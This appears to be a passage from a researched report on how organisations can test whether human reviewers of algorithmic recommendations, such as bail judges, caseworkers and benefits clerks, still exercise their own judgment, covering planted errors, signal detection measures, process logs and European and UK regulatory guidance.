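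Records of evaluators' mouse clicks offer some support for this. When the AI failed an entry on a factual point and gave a rationale, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to pass the entry anyway. They may have overridden the AI because they had looked more closely. But as Lane and colleagues note, they may also have disagreed first and then looked for material to justify their view.

Since every evaluator who saw advice on an entry saw the same advice, the experiment can't show how many would have passed a rejected entry if GPT-4 had recommended passing it.

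### Planting errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong output placed among real ones to see whether the reviewer rejects it. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. While a security officer screens bags, software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The officer decides whether to stop the bag, and the software then reveals the fake threat, whether or not the officer caught it. Over many shifts, the airport learns what share of the projected threats each officer catches.

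Threat image projection changes the X-ray image rather than the advice, because the officer is looking for the threat directly. To test whether officers rely too much on detection software, an airport would insert an image of a gun and have the software mark the bag as clear. An officer who stops the bag has seen something the software didn't report.

A reviewer who rejects every output catches all the planted errors, so the share caught is not enough by itself. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate two things that the override rate combines. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how ready they are to reject outputs in general.

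The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything that looks worse than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right outputs, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

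d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so a share of 50 percent becomes 0 and a share of 80 percent becomes 0.84.

Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 5 percent of the outputs. The first chooses at random and, on average, overrides 1 of the 20 wrong outputs and 49 of the 980 right ones. Both shares are 5 percent, so d′ is 0. The second overrides 16 of the wrong outputs and 34 of the right ones. These shares are 80 percent and 3.5 percent, which convert to z-scores of 0.84 and −1.82, so d′ is about 2.7.

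Reviewers with the same sensitivity can also have very different override rates if their thresholds differ:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 980) | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 49 | 5% | 0 |
| Attentive | 16 | 34 | 5% | 2.7 |
| Attentive, reluctant to reject | 7 | 1 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Attentive, quick to reject | 19 | 148 | 16.7% | 2.7 |

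When errors are this rare, the override rate mostly reflects how many correct outputs a reviewer rejects. A perfect reviewer would override only 2 percent of outputs.

In ordinary work, nobody knows which 20 outputs are wrong, and finding out would mean rechecking all 1,000. Planting 20 known errors takes much less work, but the estimate is still rough. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent, which puts d′ between about 2.0 and 3.2. With only one planted error per person, a study can estimate detection only for the group. Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into each coding session in one test, and 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. If they also rejected 3 percent of ordinary prompts, as the company's users do, the group's d′ would be about 0.8, which is better than chance but poor for a command that was clearly dangerous.

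### More overrides, less discrimination

Shaw and Nave's experiments can be analysed in the same way, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. In their second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. The table covers only problems on which people consulted the chatbot, and the overall rate assumes that it was wrong half the time:

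| Condition | Overrode wrong advice | Overrode right advice | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 14% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 23% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 16% | 0.3 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 25% | 1.2 |

The d′ values are approximate, since they treat a whole group's answers as if one person had given them. Still, the people with 30 seconds overrode the chatbot most often and were the only group that rejected right advice more often than wrong advice. An auditor who saw only their override rate might conclude they were the most independent. Some of those overrides may just be missed deadlines, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong answers.

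Pay and feedback raised the override rate by 9 points and made people much better at choosing what to override. They rejected wrong advice twice as often and correct advice slightly less often. This suggests that people in the other groups could have caught more errors, and that their low d′ wasn't purely due to a lack of ability. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of learning that the chatbot was often wrong. Even with pay and feedback, people followed wrong advice in 57.7 percent of consultations.

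### A new recommendation in Kentucky

A court is unlikely to give judges deliberately wrong recommendations about real defendants. But a policy change can alter the recommendations for some defendants and not others, which creates a natural experiment.

Judges in Kentucky already had a prediction of each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested when a new policy took effect in June 2011. The policy recommended that judges not set money bail, which requires a defendant to post money to leave jail, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants. Albright compared how decisions changed in the two groups and found that lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases.

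The recommendation caused only part of this rise, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk prediction, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already been using the prediction, Albright compared decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. The risk level changes there but the recommendation doesn't, so a jump in decisions shows that judges were using the risk level. They appeared to have used it in about 80 percent of cases before the policy. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had been lenient in half of those cases before, a 30 percent rise would bring that to 65 percent.

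A second check was limited to people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from a prediction of low risk. The rate of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Many bail decisions therefore depended on the recommendation, but if it worked by reducing the blame for mistakes, as Albright suggests, the judges may still have been assessing defendants. Suppose a judge thought a defendant should go home without paying, but had set money bail for fear of a bad headline. If the recommendation eases that fear and the judge drops the money bail, the decision follows the advice and also reflects the judge's own assessment better than before. Another judge might have given up their own assessment, believing that money bail was necessary but dropping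 it because following the policy was safer. Albright's results are consistent with both cases.

Other natural experiments suggest that recommendations affect official decisions. Albright cites research on US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the system stopped recommending release, though its risk predictions changed at the same time. Another study found that miscalculated sentence recommendations in Maryland, whether too high or too low, changed the sentences judges gave. As De-Arteaga and colleagues describe its results, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly light for a violent offence, but tended to discount those that were mistakenly heavy. A judge who was copying recommendations would have followed both kinds of mistake equally.

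These effects are large compared with what researchers usually find. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessments in criminal courts and concluded that the assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Part of the difference is probably that Albright's 30 to 40 percent applies to marginal cases, where advice is most likely to change the decision. An average over all defendants includes many whom a judge would release or detain whatever the advice.

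### Wrong scores in Pennsylvania

The reverse test keeps the advice the same and changes the case, and it is closer to the definition of retained judgment. A software fault in Allegheny County made something like this test possible.

After the county introduced its risk score for child welfare calls in August 2016, database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real history, so call workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared families whose displayed scores were similar. If workers had blindly followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated these families at the same rate whether or not the scores were correct.

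Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. For families whose correct score would have required a supervisor's approval to close the case, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations mostly supported the workers' decisions. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

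Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly tended to discount them only in the highest range. When the display wrongly put a family in the group whose cases needed a supervisor's approval to close, workers still investigated 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for all families displayed in that group. The approval requirement may partly explain this, since it made closing a case take extra effort.

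This is some of the best evidence that officials using an algorithm at work retained judgment, but the tool may still have influenced them. The investigation rate among families whose correct score was in the approval group rose from 58 to 71 percent after officials began using the tool.

However, the fault did not affect families at random. A wrong zero can only appear where the true value isn't zero, so the fault probably affected families with long records more than others. The workers could see those records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the results. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Staff who trained with the score from their first day, or who couldn't open the records, might do much worse.

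### Testing people on real cases

De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomized field trial of this would not be ethically feasible. Giving a low score to a child in danger, to see whether anyone notices, could leave the child in danger. Threat image projection mostly avoids this problem because the software reveals the fictional threat before the bag moves on. A benefits agency could similarly hold the decision on any claim with a planted error until the software had corrected the error, or plant errors only in copies of claims it had already settled. The test would still take up reviewers' time and might delay real applicants.

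Planting errors also means deceiving staff. The agency can reduce the deception by telling everyone in advance that some outputs will be false, without revealing which. But people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so a d′ of 2.7 might describe only how they work under test. This is a serious flaw if the agency runs the test for one week a year, but it matters much less if planted errors are always present, because the careful checking is then how people normally work.

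The main benefit of planted errors may even be the extra vigilance they prompt. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If an algorithm makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer may go weeks without finding one. With 20 planted errors added to every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer has an error to find about twenty times as often. Some regulators recommend planted errors for this kind of reason, but using them takes considerable resources. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts resource-intensive tests of people at work with checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective.

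Planted errors could make people distrust a good algorithm, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is mildly reassuring, because people who received feedback that exposed the chatbot's errors rejected correct advice less often than people who received no feedback. A reviewer with a backlog might react differently, especially if nobody explained which errors were planted.

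Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Someone designing a test is likely to choose obvious mistakes, such as a claimant aged 212 or a gun in the middle of a suitcase. Real errors often go unnoticed because the algorithm and the reviewer rely on the same faulty record. If a reviewer caught 16 of 20 planted errors but only 3 of 20 real ones, an agency relying on the test would greatly overestimate how many real errors the reviewer catches. The agency could base its planted errors on real mistakes found in audits, though this leaves out the mistakes that auditors also missed. The test should also include both scores that are too high and scores that are too low, because a test in Allegheny County that used only scores that were too low would have made the call workers look excellent at catching errors.

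### Careful people who miss errors

One could also object that detecting errors is a matter of accuracy, which is separate from control. This is largely true of low scores. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews could barely do better than guessing. Someone who studied every review and overrode the AI whenever they disagreed would still have had a d′ close to 0, even though all their decisions depended on their own assessment. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice. They may have checked more often, or they may have been better at noticing the trick when they did check.

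A high d′ is much more informative. Apart from luck, a reviewer will reject wrong outputs more often than right ones only if some difference between them affects the decision. Usually the reviewer detects that difference by assessing the case, but there are exceptions. The planted errors might appear in a slightly different font, or the reviewer might reject everything from one office because its data are known to be bad. And if the planted errors are all glaring, a high d′ shows only that the reviewer would stop a glaring error.

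A doctor who has good reason to follow an algorithm without reworking each dose will also score low, because she will follow the planted errors too. To test whether she still controls her decision to defer, a hospital would have to make the algorithm temporarily worse in a simulation and see whether she stopped following it. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment stayed confident when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers, which suggests that people may not notice a decline unless someone tells them how their decisions turned out.

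An agency can test whether an officer still controls decisions, without judging their accuracy, by using the officer's own past decisions as the standard. Suppose an officer decided 80 claims without any advice last year. The agency now returns copies of them, 40 chosen at random with a software recommendation that matches the officer's original decision and 40 with the opposite recommendation. If the officer repeats the original decision on 36 of the first 40 and 32 of the second, the recommendation has made little difference. If the figures are 36 and 8, the officer's decisions mostly follow the software. The officer might remember some of the claims, which would make the decisions look more independent than they are, so the agency should choose ordinary claims and wait a long time before returning them. It should also check whether the opposite recommendations point out real mistakes,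 because an officer who changes a decision for that reason has used judgment.

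## Looking for what the person added to the decision

A court can compare its judges' past decisions with what happened afterwards, and look for signs that the judges contributed something the algorithm did not. It can do this without giving the judges the same cases again with different recommendations, which would be difficult.

### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 12 percent of cases where the algorithm recommended release, 54 percent of cases where it recommended detention, and 18 percent of cases overall.

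The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends. A judge who overrides the algorithm may want to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or may disagree about which defendants are risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. At that rate, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release would release the same 80, with the same misconduct rate. If the misconduct rates differ, the judge must have released different people.

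Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. But the city's rota assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The defendants whom lenient judges released therefore give some idea of how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to the point where a judge releases everyone, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

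On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. These shares are uncertain (the standard error on the last one is 14 points), but the average gap is much more certain. The gap doesn't seem to come from judges caring more about serious crimes than missed court dates, since the results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent offences.

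### Bad decisions that were still the judge's own

This is a strong argument for automating bail decisions if the only aim is to reduce misconduct, but it doesn't show that the judges had stopped deciding. Judges who copied every recommendation would have matched the algorithm, and judges who released people at random would have had a misconduct rate of about 14.7 percent on average. A judge who reliably does worse than that must be responding badly to something about the defendants.

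Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a less skilled group, who very likely did worse than the algorithm, and a more skilled group of everyone else. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm in the first group and 1.5 points lower in the second. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Release rates fell by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, and the drop was almost identical in both groups. A supervisor who knew only how often judges overrode the algorithm, or how strongly they responded to its recommendations, could not have told the groups apart.

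The less skilled judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. This may be a poor way to assess a defendant, but it is the judge's own assessment, and a different address could have changed the decision.

Some of their other decisions are harder to count as retained judgment. After less skilled judges heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The more skilled judges showed no detectable change. NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), includes a plot in which the less skilled judges' release rate is about 12 points lower two shifts after such a case. Across all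 the judges, the extra detentions were concentrated among people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so the judges were overriding it more often. The cause had nothing to do with the defendants in those cases, though an auditor might have welcomed the extra overrides as a sign of independence.

### Private information

Indirect evidence suggests that the more skilled judges made good use of private information, meaning facts about a case that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to predict the more skilled judges' release decisions and another to predict the less skilled judges', using only information that the algorithm also had. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The more skilled judges did better than the model that predicted their decisions, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. Factors missing from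 the models therefore appear to have improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second group's.

Survey answers from 28 of the judges offer a clue about what judges added to the decision. More skilled judges reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while less skilled judges reported giving more weight to race.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that an algorithm's data leave out, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's own fatigue. Either can make a judge depart from the recommendation, and researchers can tell them apart only by looking at outcomes. The method therefore detects private information only when people use it well. It would miss the contribution of a judge who assesses the defendant, notices remorse, and wrongly takes it as a sign of low risk.

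In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced tests for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who appeared to hire against the tests' recommendations made worse hires on average than other managers with similar applicants. They were certainly choosing whom to hire, even if the firm would have done better without their choices.

### A test for information the algorithm did not have

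*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct way to look for private information, and it can detect that information even when the person is less accurate than the algorithm.

One study covered 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. It leaves out other things doctors may learn by talking to a patient, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The doctors admitted 86 percent of patients, and 55 percent of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and would have missed hardly any more of those who needed care.

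Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors used information that was not in the score by pairing patients who were identical on all nine facts. A bad outcome meant needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital after being sent home. Suppose the doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of the two later had a bad outcome. If the doctors were using only the nine facts, that patient would be the admitted one about half the time. Swapping the two decisions would be as likely to improve the doctors' record as to worsen it.

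| Pairs examined | Swap makes the record worse | Swap makes it better | Chance of doing this well without extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Under 0.1% |

In the largest of these samples, the doctors chose correctly in 42 of the 44 pairs where a swap would have mattered. This is very unlikely to be luck, since it is like getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

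Passing this test is good evidence that at least some decisions depended on more than the algorithm's inputs. Someone who copies the algorithm can pass only by luck, because two patients with identical inputs get identical recommendations. But 956 of the 1,000 pairs were uninformative, mostly because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients. The result also pools many doctors, so a few perceptive ones could have produced it while some of their colleagues followed the score.

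A decision can also affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. A patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to get urgent treatment than an equally ill patient at home, and the doctor who admitted them would then look perceptive. This is probably less of a problem here, because a specialist usually decided on treatment and the researchers counted patients who had to come back. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

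### Why failing the test does not prove surrender

The table shows one way that people can fail the test while using their own judgment. With only 100 pairs, the same doctors would have missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, because the researchers would have had less evidence about them.

People also fail this test if they have nothing to add. A clerk who checks pension applications by hand has the same facts as the software, so the clerk's decisions can't add any information, even though the clerk would reject a recommendation that broke the rules.

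A third group has private information but misuses it. Bail judges who detain people because of an out-of-state address could easily fail, because passing requires decisions that match outcomes better than chance. Failing is therefore evidence of surrender only if we have separate reason to think the person had useful private information and could use it. An experienced nurse who talks to every patient and still fails on 10,000 cases would be much more worrying than the pension clerk.

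The test is harder to apply when people intervene instead of predicting. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to college advisers at Georgia State University, who used a risk algorithm and met regularly with students. Five kinds of intervention passed the test, and the researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used information outside the algorithm to target two-thirds of their interventions.

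But Schechtman and colleagues also prove that such data alone can't establish expert targeting. Suppose students whom advisers sent to a tutor later got better grades than students with similar records. The advisers may have picked students who would benefit, or they may have chosen at random and tutoring helps everyone. Conversely, if advisers give extra help to students in a family crisis, those students may still do worse than average, and the help may look harmful. Two out of three is better read as the share of interventions that could have involved expert targeting than the share that did.

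The researchers therefore also read 1,888 comments advisers had written about their meetings. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together. The algorithm had no record of this condition. A comment like this is much better evidence of judgment than the student's grades are, though it can't show that the timetable improved those grades.

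### Differences between reviewers

An organisation without good data on outcomes can still compare its staff with each other. In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges varied widely in how often they followed recommendations to release defendants. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

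Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and one follows 35 percent of recommendations to release while the other follows 75 percent. For at least 40 of every 100 defendants recommended for release, the decision would depend on which judge they got. Both judges receive the same recommendations, so the algorithm alone can't determine the outcome in those cases.

This shows that the judge matters, but not that the judge is responding to the individual defendant. A judge might refuse to release anyone charged with a felony and follow the recommendation for everyone else, without reading further. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who departed from the recommendations often did so because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The tool already had this information, so many of these judges may have been applying a stricter standard instead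 of noticing something new. The researchers could not explain half of the variation between judges using what they knew about them.

The stricter standard does not seem to have made the public safer. Judges who followed the recommendations more often released over three times as many defendants as judges who followed them less often, but reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups.

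Comparing judges who release the same share of people is more informative. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, misconduct rates among such judges differed by 6.6 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Those judges were probably releasing different people, which a difference in strictness alone can't explain.

Fifty pension clerks who all know the rules should reach the same decisions, so a lack of variation would not show that they had given up their own judgment either. Wide variation can also be a reason for complaint. *Judging Risk* describes a lawsuit over bail in Harris County, Texas, in which a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial department's recommendations to release defendants as much as 66 percent of the time. Those judges were clearly not approving whatever the department recommended, but the courts held that the county's system was unconstitutional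 because individual judges' bail decisions were arbitrary in practice.

### How quickly people decide

Computers often record how a person reached a decision as well as the decision itself. These process traces include the time the person spent, the records they opened, where they looked and the reasons they wrote down. Time is usually the easiest to get, and a very short time looks like strong evidence that the person didn't exercise judgment.

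A short hearing does not necessarily mean that the judge approved a recommendation without thinking. The bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues describe generally lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. But the judges had generally made their decisions beforehand, from the written report, and used the hearing mostly to announce them. They overrode nearly one recommendation in five.

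People can review an AI's suggestion in seconds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people online predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice, which took a median of 5.9 seconds. To check attention, the researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people who should have seen it missed it.

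This is weaker evidence of surrendered judgment than it looks, because the participants had already considered the student and made a choice. In every case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with that choice, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. People who ignored the content of the suggestion, or accepted it whatever it was, would have had no reason to take longer when the AI disagreed.

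Quick final choices were no less accurate than slow ones:

| Time on final choice | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

Easy cases probably explain part of this, since people tend to be both fast and right on them. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that a few seconds is always too little time.

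People can also make up their minds before advice arrives, even when nobody asks them for a first answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 experiment with simulated medical emergencies, participants said the system's recommendations often appeared after they had reached an initial decision. Several said a recommendation they disagreed with had made them reflect. If a log started timing when the recommendation appeared, quick agreement from participants who had already decided would look careless.

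A fast approval is good evidence of surrender when the person couldn't have known anything about the case beforehand and didn't have time to read it. If a clerk opens a 30-page file along with its recommendation and approves it four seconds later, the clerk has not read the file. One such approval might have an innocent explanation, such as a phone call about the case that morning, but two hundred in a day almost certainly don't. Even then, we can't tell from the times whether the clerk has surrendered judgment or is deliberately deferring to a tool with a good record.

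The time people need to judge for themselves depends on the task. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI's advice only slightly more weight with a ten-second countdown for each image than without one, so ten seconds was evidently enough for many of them to keep their own view.

Review time also depends on what is on the screen. Spillner and colleagues estimate that people took about four times as long over their final choice with a written explanation as with none. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people responded most slowly when the AI's explanation was extremely persuasive in style. If an agency added long explanations to its software, review times might rise even if its staff paid no more attention to the cases.

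### Slow decisions

A long review is weak evidence of judgment. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a fictional bone disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI's help. Some participants read that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn a £4.50 bonus. The others read that it was mild and expected at most £1.50. With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was more likely to end up sharing the AI's mistakes.

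In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, but this link disappeared in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have been less sure of their own judgment and so deferred to the AI. If so, they thought about the decision for longer but contributed less to it.

Whether the time varies with the case is a better sign than the average time. A clerk who spends four seconds on both a one-page claim and a 40-page one probably isn't reading either. Slowing down for the longer file, or for one with contradictory documents, suggests the clerk is at least looking at its contents. The agency would need to check that the software isn't just loading longer files more slowly.

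### Records opened, eye movements and written reasons

For the call about the nine-year-old, a log of which documents the caseworker opened could have shown whether they had looked at the teacher's account. Not opening a file is fairly strong evidence that someone didn't assess what was in it, unless they already knew the family. Opening it is much weaker evidence that they did, because a person can open a document without reading it. If staff learn that managers are counting which files they open, they will probably open everything.

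Eye tracking has the same asymmetry. A radiologist who never looked at part of a scan can't have judged whether there was a tumour there, but one who did look may not have thought about what they saw. Eye tracking is also impractical in most workplaces, and staff would have good reason to dislike it.

Written reasons come closest to a record of the person's assessment, but people can write them to justify a decision they made on other grounds. A doctor may write "Will monitor" only to dismiss a drug warning. Judges can also cite an algorithm for a decision that was their own. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Someone reading the record of such a hearing would conclude that the judge had deferred to the score, when the judge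 may have cited it only because it supported what they already wanted to do.

A reason like "the student can't walk far between classes" is more convincing than "professional judgment" because it gives a specific fact that the algorithm didn't have and that somebody else can check. But usually only people who depart from the routine have such a fact to report. A caseworker who reads an ordinary file and agrees with an ordinary recommendation may have nothing to write except "I agree", and someone who hadn't read the file would write the same thing.

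## Override rates as proof of human involvement in law and monitoring

Employers and public offices sometimes need evidence that their reviewers exercise judgment, because European and British law treat a decision as fully automated if nobody took a meaningful part in it, and stricter rules then apply.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with a few exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The article doesn't apply if an organisation's staff take a real part in each decision, so the organisation has a strong reason to show that they do. Green surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20 restrict solely automated decisions.

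*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes European guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A reviewer who rejects recommendations by rolling a die would be a good example of fabrication.

The UK now has its own version, Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The consequences are milder than in the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that the law has moved from prohibiting most such decisions to requiring safeguards. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person affected about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human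 intervention.

The EU's AI Act adds a different requirement for high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that their overseers can understand their limits, read their output correctly, guard against automation bias, ignore or overrule their recommendations, and shut them down. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

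These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Bauer gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets an override rate. Article 14 concerns what overseers can do, so someone who never overrides anything could satisfy it. Bauer points out that this ability can't be seen in the system's output, and that regulators can mostly observe only procedure, such as whether staff had training. Procedure is a poor substitute for evidence of the ability itself. In a trial Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with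 AI assistance.

### What regulators suggest counting

In March 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published a consultation text that describes counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output as a simple method that can be a "starting point for further investigation". The text also suggests planting misleading data or outputs, and regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm.

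Another of its suggestions suits fraud teams, who often see only the people an algorithm has flagged. The organisation can mix in some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag, so that investigators can't assume everyone in the queue is suspicious. If investigators find problems with the random people as often as with the flagged ones, either the algorithm is useless or the investigators are treating a place in the queue as evidence.

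On 23 July 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority issued its final guidance on meaningful human intervention. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists override rates among the metrics the authority recommends for continuous monitoring.

Two weeks later the authority applied the guidance to the Dutch tax office, which was using more than 100 tools to select cases for extra attention. The office reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority replied that the office still had to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. It defines intervention as meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. This is close to retained judgment, and a count of overrides can't establish it.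 The authority adds that time pressure or an unclear system can interfere so much that the decision still counts as solely automated.

In the *Human review* page of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and reviewers to have manageable caseloads and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It lists mystery shopping with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider. On 31 March 2026, the ICO published more detailed draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice.

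The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, gives the most detail on measurement. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency and error detection rate as examples of performance indicators. It also includes recording and analysing every override, planting anomalies, and periodically testing staff without the system. The EDPS intends the checklist for self-assessment and warns that it is not a formal test of compliance.

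The Dutch consultation text, the ICO toolkit and the EDPS checklist all treat overrides as something to monitor, but none gives a target rate.

### Green candidates and red candidates

British organisations rarely describe their decisions as automated. Only 1 percent of businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and the ICO notes that many classify their systems as "decision support" instead. Of organisations that had adopted AI, 84 percent said they check its outputs. In its impact assessment, the ICO largely accepts these labels and infers that full automation is rare because people stay involved.

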